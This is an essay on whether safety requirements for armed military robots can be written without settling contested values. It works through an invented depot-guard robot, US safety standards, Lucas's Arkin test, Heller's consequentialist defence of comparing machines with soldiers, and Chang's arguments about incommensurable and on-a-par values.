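# Can safety requirements for military robots be written without taking sides on contested ethical values?

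## What a safety specification is and what the dispute is about

A military robot is a machine that armed forces operate by remote control, or that runs partly or wholly by itself, to carry supplies, clear mines, keep watch or attack an enemy. An army that buys one needs a safety specification for it, as it does for a truck or a shell. The specification is a set of written requirements stating which harms the robot must avoid, how often it may fail, and how its makers must show that it meets these requirements. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what writing a specification for an armed robot involves. Some regard it as technical and legal work that a competent team can finish without settling any moral dispute. Others hold that the team takes sides in moral disputes as it writes, whether or not anyone on it notices.

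### Robots and autonomous weapons

Most military robots have a person at the controls. Some armies now use them on a large scale. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that robots had carried out 22,000 missions for Ukraine's forces in three months.

A smaller number of systems are autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Governments and scholars have argued for years over the exact definition. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one could agree on what the term meant. That September, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a working characterisation close to the definition above. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a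 system can do, not on what it was designed for. The chair also made a distinction that matters for guard robots. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular group of targets, such as an enemy formation they have located, they have made the selection themselves. If they only describe a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system counts as autonomous.

Such weapons predate the debate about them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles closing on a warship, dates from the 1970s. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, names Phalanx and a land-based defence against rockets and mortar shells, and notes that the US military has had such defensive systems for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, which its computer compares with a stored library of enemy air-defence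 radars. If the signal matches, the drone dives at the source, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode that works similarly with camera images, matching them against features of target types that its software has learned beforehand.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes the Harpy and the SPICE-250 and points out how much people decide before launch. They determine that an active enemy radar is a lawful target, assemble the library, and set the confidence required for a match. They leave the machine to find one particular object and attack it.

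### The robot at the depot

In an invented example, an army keeps fuel, ammunition and food in a fenced depot where thirty soldiers sleep. A public road sixty metres from the fence carries village traffic, including farmers on foot with tools over their shoulders, schoolchildren, motorcycles and the occasional truck. Twice in the past year, armed men have come up from the road at night and shot at the sentries.

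The army wants a tracked robot with a machine gun to patrol the fence in place of soldiers. The robot has daylight and thermal cameras. Its software scores how closely each person in view matches a stored profile of an attacker, and the gun may fire if the score is above a set threshold. An operator inside the depot can watch the pictures and stop the robot while the radio link holds. Even with the operator watching, the robot is an autonomous weapon in the sense the UN group adopted, because the profile describes a category of people rather than specific individuals.

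### From hazards to accepted risk

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out the armed forces' general method for safety work, which the depot robot's designers could follow from start to finish. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the standard, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version.

The work begins with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintended harm. A mishap is the harmful event itself. At the depot, software that confuses a hoe with a rifle is a hazard, and the resulting shooting of a farmer is a mishap. The department defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No gun could meet that definition if it included the deaths the gun is meant to cause, so the department's definition of a mishap covers only unintentional death and injury. A stray bullet hitting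 a villager is a mishap, but the robot shooting an attacker as planned is not. The definition is less clear about a villager whose death the planners foresaw and accepted as a side effect of a lawful attack. Military lawyers use the rule of proportionality for that case.

Next the team assigns each possible mishap to one of the standard's four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could result in a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disability and losses of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. Marginal mishaps make someone miss at least one day of work, and negligible ones cause no missed workdays.

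The team then estimates how likely the mishap is, on a scale from frequent to improbable, where improbable generally means less than one in a million. (A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist at all.) Severity and probability together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
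| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death that is unlikely but possible during the robot's service life, for instance, comes out as a serious risk.

The table ranks risks, but a specification must also state how often a given failure may happen before the system counts as unacceptable. This tolerable failure rate has to be a number that testers can check. According to Hall, US weapons programmes write such requirements as a threshold that the system must reach and an objective that its makers aim for. In one of Hall's examples, a system must pass on data about a person it is tracking within ten seconds, and the objective is five. If a weapon misses a safety threshold, its requirements can lose their official validation, which puts the programme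 in doubt.

The standard then ranks design measures by how well they work. The best is a design choice that removes the hazard. For example, the army could put an unarmed robot at the fence and let it raise the alarm. If that will not work, the designers can make the mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps with a mounting that physically prevents the barrel from pointing at the road. Next come engineered devices, such as one that locks the trigger when the radio link drops, and then warning devices, such as a siren. Signs, training and written procedures come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone for the two most severe categories of mishap. The aim throughout is the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

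The team must then verify, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that each measure is in place and works. For the depot robot, volunteers might walk past the fence several thousand times at dusk, carrying rakes, umbrellas and dummy rifles.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all design and operating measures, and someone must accept or refuse it. A briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, lists "residual mishap risk" as a term that the 2012 revision of the standard eliminated, but the revision kept the acceptance step. Before the army exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept the risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's military users must also agree. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the proper authority is willing to accept without further measures.

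Robots add difficulties that the general method does not specifically address. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplements the standard to cover robots. One concern it covers is an autonomous system that causes unintended harm while completing its mission. The guide's precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from them if it records its engineering reasons. The official who accepts the risk should then approve any risk the departure adds.

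### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict binds the army that will use the robot, so engineers already have some requirements to work from. The chair of the UN expert group presented its report at a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and the agreed points included that this law applies to autonomous weapons. Three duties under it affect the design.

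Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Under this rule, the men who come to shoot at the sentries are lawful targets but the farmer with the hoe is not.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose two gunmen fire at the depot from behind a stopped bus. They are lawful targets, but shooting back with a machine gun may still be unlawful because of the risk to the passengers.

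The principle of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, this includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari reads this duty as applying to the specific person or object under attack. On this reading, even if armed raiders are lawful targets, the attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that the figure at the fence is a raider.

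Armies add their own orders on when and how soldiers may use force, called rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law. The depot's commander might forbid shooting before a spoken warning, or shooting towards the road during school hours.

### The separation claim

The dispute is about the separation claim, which holds that people can write safety requirements without making contested value choices. A value choice is contested if it depends on how much different goods or lives count and informed people disagree about the answer. The claim has three versions, which differ in strength.

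The limited claim is that some safety requirements need no contested value choice. One clear example is enough to establish it.

The conditional claim is that once the law and the military's orders are in place, a team can write all the safety requirements without making any contested value choices itself. On this view, diplomats and generals have already made such choices, and the engineers take the results as given, as they do the weight of the gun. To refute the claim, a critic has to find a requirement that law, orders and engineering together leave open, and that the team can complete only by deciding a contested question of value.

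The full claim is that the whole design can proceed without any ethical judgement, disputed or not. This covers the choice of weapon and mission as well as the safety requirements. Someone who rejects the full claim can still accept either of the weaker ones.

The philosopher George Lucas argues that safety requirements can be separated from contested ethical values because a military robot need only be safe, reliable and lawful. The main counter-argument appeals to incommensurability, the idea that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

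Much confusion in this debate comes from treating "free of values" and "resting on values nobody disputes" as the same thing. Stating the temperature at which a propellant ignites involves no value judgement, but requiring that a shell not explode in storage does, because it assumes that the lives of the soldiers in the depot, and the depot itself, are worth the price of a better fuse. Nobody contests that judgement. Generals and pacifists would both accept it, and Hall lists safe storage as a standard part of US weapon safety reviews. A defender of the limited or the conditional claim can therefore admit that safety requirements are full of values, so long as all sides share them. The shell requirement does refute the full claim if that claim is read literally, so its defenders presumably mean that the designers need no ethical reflection of their own beyond what everyone takes for granted.

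Disagreement alone does not make a choice a contested value choice. Two engineers may disagree about how often a robot's thermal camera mistakes a hoe for a rifle, and a month of trials will settle that. They may also agree completely that the robot must not shoot farmers, but disagree about how many raiders it should let through to avoid doing so. Trials cannot settle that question, though a law or an order might.

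Official practice can be read as supporting either side. The Department of Defense presents its robot safety guide partly as a practical way to apply two of its ethical principles for AI, "reliable" and "governable". CNA (2021), a US research organisation, set out to turn policy and ethics principles for autonomous systems into requirements that engineers can measure and test. Someone who thinks safety can be separated from contested ethical values can take these efforts as a sign that the ethics of a robot is a matter of sound engineering, while an opponent can answer that the engineering was already ethical work.

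### What the depot robot's designers must decide

Between the army's request and a finished robot, the design team and the officials above it face at least these decisions:

- Which harms go on the hazard list. Injuries to villagers and soldiers clearly belong there. It is less clear whether the loss of the depot does, if raiders overrun it because the gun stayed silent.
- What rate of wrongful shootings to tolerate, and how to count it: per year, per robot, or per person who walks past the fence.
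- What score a match must reach before the gun may fire. A lower bar means more false positives, in which the software treats a non-target as a target. A higher bar means more false negatives, in which it fails to recognise a real one.
- Whether a warning must come first. A warning gives a lost farmer the chance to turn back and a raider the chance to take cover.
- How much danger the soldiers should bear for the villagers' sake. Reducing the danger to one's own soldiers is called force protection, and it is the reason the army wants the robot. Sending a sentry out to look at every doubtful figure would protect the villagers better and undo part of that gain.
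- What the robot does when the radio link fails at night: lock the gun, or carry on.
- Which of these settings to fix at the factory, and which to leave to the depot's commander.
- How many trials count as proof, with what sorts of people and in what weather.
- Who accepts the residual risk, and whether anyone speaks for the village at that point.

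## The argument that safety can be specified without settling ethics

Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, complained that people who argue about military robots mean incompatible things by "ethics". Some mean their own or their culture's intuitions about right conduct, some mean good results, and some mean only obeying the law. Three people might call the depot robot unethical for different reasons: one believes that no machine should kill a human being, another expects more farmers to die, and a third doubts that the robot can recognise a surrender. Evidence that satisfies one will not persuade the other two. Many engineers and soldiers, meanwhile, assume that anyone who raises "ethics" opposes new technology.

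Lucas, who taught philosophy at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed engineering specifications. Builders who could not meet them would have to stop until they could. He argues that a robot needs to be "safe and reliable", but not ethical, and certainly not more humane than a soldier. By "safe and reliable" he means that the robot does what its makers programmed it to do without error or accident, and that its programming conforms to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

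The argument is that a machine has no beliefs or intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime or be held responsible for one. Only its behaviour matters, and the law and the army's orders already describe the behaviour that people want from it. Engineers can turn those descriptions into requirements, and testers can check whether the machine meets them. Lucas thought that software capable of moral reasoning might one day exist, but considered arguments about it a distraction from this more feasible task.

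Lucas also opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which he considered premature and unenforceable. He preferred "soft law", in which the people who develop and use a technology write down the standards they already share. His draft has eleven precepts, and he invited readers to correct it.

### The Arkin test

The fifth precept is the most important. Lucas calls it the modified "Arkin test" after Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has designed software meant to make armed robots obey the laws of war. A robot passes if its makers can show that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances. An army may then use it alongside soldiers or in their place. Lucas compares this with the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. He admits that calling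 the Arkin test a test of robot "morality" is somewhat misleading, since it measures only compliance with law.

To apply the test under Precept 10, someone must first measure how well people perform in the conditions where the army expects to use the robot. The robot must match or beat those figures. Under Precept 11, procurement officials write the figures into the contract.

At the depot, the army could post sentries with blank ammunition along the fence for several weeks and send volunteers towards them at night, some playing raiders and some playing lost villagers. The sentries might fire at six of every thousand harmless visitors and fail to fire at one raider in twenty. The robot would then face the same volunteers on similar nights, and it would pass if it made no more mistakes of either kind than the sentries did.

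The test has an advantage for anyone who wants to keep ethical disputes out of the specification. The design team can adopt the level of risk that already exists with human sentries, whose mistakes most governments accept, instead of deciding from scratch how many wrongful shootings are tolerable. A robot that does no worse seems to give nobody a new reason to complain.

In *Robot Morality*, Green summarised a talk in which Lucas said that engineers usually start with easy cases and leave the hard ones until later. Robots might patrol zones where people are generally not allowed long before they could cope with ground fighting in Afghanistan. A robot under attack can also hold its fire, because it can bear damage that a soldier cannot. Lucas thought armies should use robots if they ever became better than people at judging the legal and moral side of a situation.

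### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2013) criticised researchers who wanted to build moral theories into machines and argued over which to choose. In his view, no choice could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms differ between people and cultures. He concluded that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than capable of moral debate. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people can live with robots whose values differ from theirs as long as everyone keeps to a mutually acceptable law.

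This lends some support to the separation claim. Villagers, soldiers and taxpayers disagree about so much that a specification requiring them to agree on a moral theory would never be finished, but they may still be able to agree on a law.

Lucas's argument needs a human benchmark and an armed autonomous robot, but Yampolskiy rejects both. He argues that people sometimes act immorally, so a machine that performs like a person will too, and that designers should not accept this from a machine. He also holds that a machine should never be in a position to end a human life. In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Muehlhauser asked him how safety engineering differs from machine ethics. Yampolskiy answered that safety engineering treats an AI system as a product, and the only concern is whether it strictly follows its formal specifications. He gave military drones as an example. A drone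 that finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide can remain a tool, he said, but a fully autonomous drone has to make an ethical decision about which people are enemies "worthy of killing". By that standard, the depot robot falls outside safety engineering if it may fire without an operator's decision.

Yampolskiy's positive proposal also depends on values. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox propose a science of safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value". They are writing about machines far more capable than a sentry robot, but if safety means promoting what people value, engineers cannot specify it until someone has said what that is.

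### Dividing the labour

A defender of the separation claim can accept this and reply that lawmakers and commanders, not engineers, should say it. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) divide the work roughly this way in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. Moral philosophy and the law identify right and wrong conduct, and engineers work out how to make sure that a machine does the right thing once society has worked out what that is.

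They describe a software agent that shows how far the division can go. The agent receives a complete ranking of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other parts of the system identify which principles each possible action would breach, and the agent chooses the action that is least unethical according to the ranking. Reversing the order of two principles may change what the agent does, but the engineers do not have to rewrite how it chooses.

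Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system follows a stated rule, takes the division furthest. Engineers build a model of the states the system can be in and the steps between them. For the depot robot, a state might record whether the radio link is up, how many seconds have passed since the spoken warning, and whether the gun is locked. The engineers then write the rule as a condition on those states, for example that the gun never fires within ten seconds of the warning. A program searches the model for any sequence of steps that breaks the rule. It might find that if the link drops halfway through the warning, the software restarts with the timer already at ten. The engineers repair the fault and run the search again. When the search covers every reachable state and finds no violation, they have proved that the rule holds throughout the model, which testing at the fence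 could not do, however many nights it continued.

Verification does not depend on whether the rule is good. The same program could prove that the gun always fires at anyone within ten metres of the fence. A pacifist and a general could check either proof and agree that it was correct. Verification therefore strongly supports the limited claim that some safety work needs no contested value choice.

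It gives less support to the conditional claim that the team can write all the safety requirements once law and orders are in place. As Charisi and colleagues point out, general ethical guidelines are very abstract, while a robot receives a continuous stream of sensor readings that someone must convert into definite statements. An engineer can build in a general term only by reducing it, preferably to something with one clear interpretation. "Never fire at a civilian" becomes something like "never fire at a figure whose match score is below 0.9". The program can prove that the robot obeys the second rule, but not that this rule is an adequate version of the first. The 0.9 threshold comes from neither the law nor the depot's commander.

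### The ethics in Lucas's precepts

Lucas wanted specifications that "incorporate the main ethical concerns". Someone has to identify those concerns and decide what they require before the engineers start work. Lucas may be right that a robot needs no ethics of its own, but its specification may still depend on the ethics of the people who wrote it.

He would probably answer that they would be relying on values that nearly everyone shares. He presents the precepts as an emerging consensus among people who had been quarrelling in public, and this is plausible for some of the precepts. Hardly anyone will object to rigorous testing or to compensating people injured by a malfunction. But several of the other precepts are disputed ethical claims.

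Under Precept 2, an army owes its soldiers "every possible minimization of risk" while they carry out a lawful and justified mission. Lucas takes this from the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser, who argues that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary risk of death. The dispute is over which risks are necessary, in particular whether soldiers should accept some danger to spare civilians.

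Under Precept 3, an army owes its adversaries no such protection, since they are engaged in "presumably illegal and morally unjustifiable activities". Lucas's examples are the Taliban, al-Qaeda and drug cartels. He explains in a note that he is rejecting the idea that combat should be a fair contest, not the doctrine, associated with the philosopher Michael Walzer, that soldiers on both sides have equal moral standing. The precept still rests on a judgement about who is in the right, and armies at war usually make that judgement in their own favour. It could also affect the depot robot, because it gives the team no reason to offer raiders a chance to surrender before the gun fires if the law doesn't require one.

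Precept 5 adds a moral duty to the Arkin test. When a robot is expected both to reduce the danger to soldiers and to improve compliance with the law, using it is, in Lucas's view, "morally required". Someone who believes that no machine should kill people will reject that however well the robot performs. Lucas knew that the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed classing lethal autonomous systems as evil in themselves, alongside rape and biological weapons. If Wallach is right, Precept 1 does not cover these systems, because it allows an army to change the technology it uses for a justified mission only if the new means are not evil in themselves. Lucas replied in a footnote that the analogy was not obvious and that Wallach relied on a largely discredited argument about accountability. He may have been right, but his reply is itself a moral argument, and his specification depends on the outcome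 of that dispute.

Precept 6 forbids an army to delegate the decision to attack solely to a robot without human oversight. Lucas credits it to Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, which supports his claim that the two camps agree on some points. But the precept is hard to reconcile with the Arkin test. Suppose the radio link fails and the robot, now without oversight, still follows the law more reliably than any sentry. The robot passes the test, but Precept 6 would still forbid leaving the decision to attack to it. If safety, reliability and lawfulness were all that mattered, this ban would need some basis in the law or in the robot's performance. Lucas offers neither, so the ban looks like an independent moral requirement.

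Precept 7 requires designers and manufacturers to comply rigorously with Precepts 1 to 5, but not with the ban on delegation. Read strictly, this would make oversight the responsibility of the people who use the robot, not of those who design it. The omission may be a numbering mistake. Precept 8 refers to the duty of due care as Precept 6, although it is Precept 7, so Lucas had probably renumbered the list at some point. But a design team would need to know which reading was right, because that determines whether the robot must have a lock that works when the link fails.

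Even the rules on punishment contain a disputed value. In countries that have the death penalty, Precept 9 treats it as an appropriate punishment for criminally negligent design. Precept 11 requires engineers to sign the precepts, but an engineer who opposes capital punishment could refuse and still build a safe robot.

### Heller's case for comparing people with machines

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, gives the most developed recent defence of the Arkin test's central idea in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the relevant standard is whether a weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict at least as well as human soldiers. His reasoning is consequentialist, in that he judges weapons by their results, above all by how many civilians die and how much soldiers suffer unnecessarily.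 He finds it unacceptable that an objection to machines as such would keep autonomous weapons out of war even if they killed fewer civilians. He concedes that he cannot refute someone who starts from the opposite premise, for example that being dehumanised by a machine is worse than being killed by mistake.

Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs towards two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller grants that if the guns look real, a person would be better than a machine at recognising play. He then replaces the soldier with a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has just seen a friend die, and meets two fifteen-year-olds in the middle of a firefight. The ability to judge correctly is of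 little use to a soldier who is too tired and afraid to exercise it. Experience does not reliably help either. In one study Heller cites, experienced anti-aircraft officers showed the same biases as trainees.

Heller contradicts Precept 6 by proposing to replace human control during the attack with human certification beforehand. People who supervise autonomous weapons tend to trust them too much, but if warned about errors, they may trust a weapon too little and override it when it is right. Watching screens for hours also exhausts their attention. Before an attack, people would have time to think as they chose a lawful class of targets and confirmed that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Even people who favour autonomous weapons therefore don't all share the consensus on oversight that Lucas supposes.

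Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that sparing soldiers and civilians may make democracies more willing to go to war, although he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. No trial at the depot could detect this effect. An army that counts it as a reason against the robot has to make that decision before it starts writing the safety specification, which is a difficulty for the claim that the whole design can proceed without ethical judgement.

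### Which people set the benchmark

Applying the Arkin test requires choosing which people the robot must match. Lucas requires similar tasks and similar circumstances, which rules out comparing a robot on a dark night with a sentry at noon, but still leaves more than one possible comparison group. The sentries who fired at six harmless visitors in a thousand may have been half rested veterans, who fired at two in a thousand, and half recruits at the end of a long shift, who fired at ten. A robot that fires at five does better than the average and the recruits but worse than the veterans. Heller notes that the critics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini ask for a robot that does as well as a "competent and conscientious" soldier, while he himself insists on a comparison with soldiers as they are.

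Precept 4 also requires armies to use whichever available means are likely to comply most closely with the law. At the depot, that might be an unarmed robot backed by a rested sentry. The armed robot could then pass the Arkin test when compared with lone sentries and still be the wrong choice under Lucas's own rules.

Someone must also decide whether matching human performance is enough. Yampolskiy thinks it is not. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites research on medical errors that found less tolerance for mistakes by AI than for mistakes by people. This difference is not necessarily prejudice, since a patient may reasonably expect more of a device that its makers had years to test than of a tired doctor on a night shift. According to Bo, an international lawyer, states and developers have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous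 weapon must be, or on the error rate that would make it unlawfully indiscriminate.

The human figures are often missing as well. Bo asks how anyone can compare the two kinds of error without statistics on human mistakes in targeting. Those statistics are scarce partly because of military secrecy and partly because an error rate requires a count of all encounters, including those that ended without a mistake. An army may record the farmers its sentries shot last year, but it is unlikely to have counted the thousands who walked by unharmed. The staged trials at the depot would supply both numbers, but only for sentries who knew that nobody would shoot at them.

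Accuracy figures for machines can be just as weak. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) traced two of Heller's figures to the companies selling the products. One, of 94.78 percent, came from a firm whose software sorts pictures of consumer goods. The other, of nearly 95 percent, came from a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places such as malls and hotels. Neither company had tested its product on a battlefield. Newer software may do much better, but the army would still have to measure its accuracy at the fence.

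Bo also objects that the comparison separates people and machines that in practice work together. If the depot robot's operator fails to stop a wrongful shot because the robot has been right for three months, the mistake belongs partly to her and partly to the software. Bo cites reports about Lavender, a system that suggested people as targets to Israeli forces. One source said that staff spent about twenty seconds on each one before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. A trial of the software alone would not reveal such errors, though a trial of the robot with tired operators might.

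### When the errors fall on different people

Suppose the army settles all of this and the robot makes exactly as many mistakes as the sentries. In these invented results, volunteers playing harmless villagers walked towards the fence 10,000 times, and in a tenth of the trials they carried farm tools:

| Harmless visitors | Approaches | Wrongful shots by sentries | Wrongful shots by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
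| Carrying tools | 1,000 | 6 | 42 |
| Without tools | 9,000 | 54 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |

The robot passes the Arkin test on the total. However, a farmer with a hoe is now seven times as likely to be shot, with the chance rising from 0.6 to 4.2 percent, while the chance for everyone else has fallen by two thirds. Farmers might fairly object that the army, without asking them, has made their neighbours safer by putting farmers in more danger.

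Uneven errors of this kind are common in software that learns from examples. Bo notes that facial recognition has been more accurate for men than for women, and generally more accurate for people with lighter skin. The cause may be that some kinds of people are scarce in the training data, or that the people who label the data and evaluate the results make choices that skew them. Heller points out in his reply that human sentries have prejudices too. But a depot's sentries do not all share the same prejudices, whereas every robot running the same software is likely to make the same mistakes about the same people.

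The army could require the robot to do at least as well as sentries for every group separately. That would protect the farmers, but someone would have to list the groups, and people can be divided in almost endless ways by age, sex, clothing, disability and what they carry. A stricter rule can also lead to more deaths. If better software reduced the robot's errors among people without tools from 18 to 3 and left the 42 errors among people with tools unchanged, the total would be 45, a quarter fewer than the sentries' 60. A consequentialist who counts casualties would have a strong reason to deploy the robot. Someone who thinks that no group should bear a greater risk for the benefit of others would refuse. Both accept every number in the trial, so their disagreement is about values, and the Arkin test does not resolve it.

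### Heller's reply to his critics

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds to Bo and to Schwarz and Renic. He stresses that his standard is "strictly relational". A state must prove that a weapon does at least as well as soldiers in the particular kind of combat where the state wants to use it, but the weapon does not have to reach any fixed level of accuracy. Weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, while in dense cities they may take decades or never meet it. He describes his view as a prediction that evidence could refute, and promises to join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they cannot do better than soldiers.

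Heller accepts that missing benchmarks are a legitimate concern, since psychologists cannot put their subjects in real danger of death. Yet psychologists have studied how stress, lack of sleep and other pressures affect judgement, and armies have extensive records of soldiers' marksmanship. This evidence answers the concern only partly. The studies make it likely that soldiers err often, but a contract needs a specific error rate. The marksmanship records show how often soldiers hit what they aim at, not how often they aim at the wrong person. Heller also cites figures on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq, which are more relevant but would not give the depot team a rate for sentries watching a village road.

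Schwarz and Renic make the more basic objection that people and machines differ so deeply that judging them by one standard of effectiveness makes no sense, and that the comparison favours machines because it reduces the law to tasks machines are good at. Heller replies that much of the law does consist of such tasks. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and he has not surrendered until he shows it, for instance by raising his hands. Rules that depend on visible signs are easier for frightened people to follow, and cameras can detect those signs. Heller's reply is good where the law depends on visible signs, but the raiders at the depot wear no uniforms, so the robot has to infer from a person's behaviour whether he has come to attack.

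Heller's reply is weakest on proportionality. He admits in the 2023 article that putting numbers on military advantage and civilian harm is "inherently value-laden", and that the judgement often means comparing things with no common measure. He answers that soldiers are no better at it. That may be true, but the Arkin test requires someone to show it by counting violations. When the robot shoots a farmer by mistake, the testers can record an error because they know who he was, but for the two gunmen behind the bus, they have to decide whether shooting back would be excessive. If three military lawyers give three answers, both the sentries' and the robot's scores depend on whose answer the testers adopt.

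The testers can avoid the problem if the robot stops the same gunmen as the sentries with fewer stray bullets, because it then does better on anyone's view of what a passenger's life is worth. But if it endangers fewer passengers and also lets more gunmen escape to attack again, the testers cannot say whether it has done better or worse than the sentries until they decide how much the passengers' safety counts against the defence of the depot.

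## The argument that incommensurable values make ethical judgement unavoidable

Better instructions might not have helped the testers score the shoot-out at the bus, because there may be no common unit for measuring the passengers' safety and the defence of the depot. If so, the people who write the requirements have to use ethical judgement, since they cannot calculate the answer. The strength of this argument depends on exactly what goes wrong when values have no common unit.

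### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang defines values as incommensurable if no common unit measures them. No unit measures both a soldier's life and the price of a camera lens heater, but an army would still buy a $200 heater to keep frost off the lens if doing so saved a soldier's life every year. People often rank options whose values have no common unit, so incommensurability alone does not make a design decision hard, let alone contested.

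Two options are incomparable if no comparison can rank them at all. Chang thinks this is rarer than it looks, because two options can also be on a par, which means they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Chang's example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they worked in such different arts that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless amateur. Mozart is plainly more creative than the amateur, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers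 reject this argument.

Writers also use the terms differently. Many call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, which includes both the options Chang calls incomparable and those she calls on a par.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that the army can buy two versions of the depot robot. The slow version gives a spoken warning and waits ten seconds before it may fire, while the fast version may fire at once. Over ten years, analysts expect the slow version to cost the lives of one villager and three soldiers, and the fast version those of three villagers and one soldier. A panel has to say which is the better way to guard the depot. Chang's argument then has five steps:

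1. The panel judges that neither version is better than the other.
2. The maker adds floodlights to the slow version, which will save one villager from a broken leg. The improved slow version is better than the plain one.
3. The panel still does not judge the improved slow version to be better than the fast one. A broken leg seems too small a matter to settle who should die.
4. If the plain slow version and the fast version were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved slow version would then be better than the fast one, which contradicts step 3. So the two are not equally good.
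5. The plain slow version is therefore neither better than the fast version, nor worse, nor equally good.

Someone who counts every death the same will accept the first step but reject the third. Both versions result in four deaths, so on that view they are equally good, and adding floodlights to one makes it better than the other. The argument cannot refute this view, because it shows only what follows if the panel's judgements are reasonable. Chang cites research suggesting that people do judge as the panel does.

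The panel may simply lack information. Chang replies with the example of a diner who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier, and still finds neither tastier after a spoonful of cream is added to the pie. The diner is the authority on how the desserts taste to her, so ignorance does not explain her difficulty. Nobody has the same authority over how a villager's life compares with a soldier's. For such cases, Chang argues that people need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for what is at stake. But she concedes that higher stakes make practical certainty harder to achieve, so her reply is less convincing for weapons than for desserts.

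John Broome and other philosophers attribute the difficulty to vagueness instead. "Bald" has borderline cases that no count of hairs will settle, and "better" may have them too. It could then be neither true nor false that the slow version is better. On this view, the design team could draw a line somewhere among the borderline cases, as the law does when it fixes an age of adulthood. Chang objects that this makes the difficulty disappear too easily. Ruling that a borderline man counts as bald leaves nothing to argue about, but if an official ruled that the fast version counts as better, the families of the dead villagers would still want to know why.

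### Why the difference matters to a designer

The army has to buy one version or the other. If they are equally good, Chang holds that it may toss a coin. If they are incomparable, reason cannot settle the choice, and the army can only "plump" for one. Choosing arbitrarily is then permissible only in the weak sense that no reason counts against it, and Chang does not regard it as an exercise of reason. If the versions are on a par, tossing a coin would be irrational.

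Chang says that people who face options on a par can commit to one. They put their will behind some feature of it, such as the chance a warning gives a farmer to turn back, and so create a new reason for themselves. They can also drift, for example by taking the easiest option without standing behind it, and Chang counts that as rational too. A procurement office drifts if it accepts the maker's default delay because changing it would mean more paperwork. The possibility of drifting weakens the case that parity makes ethical reflection unavoidable, since the office can act rationally without any. But the default still determines who runs the greater risk, and the office remains responsible for accepting it.

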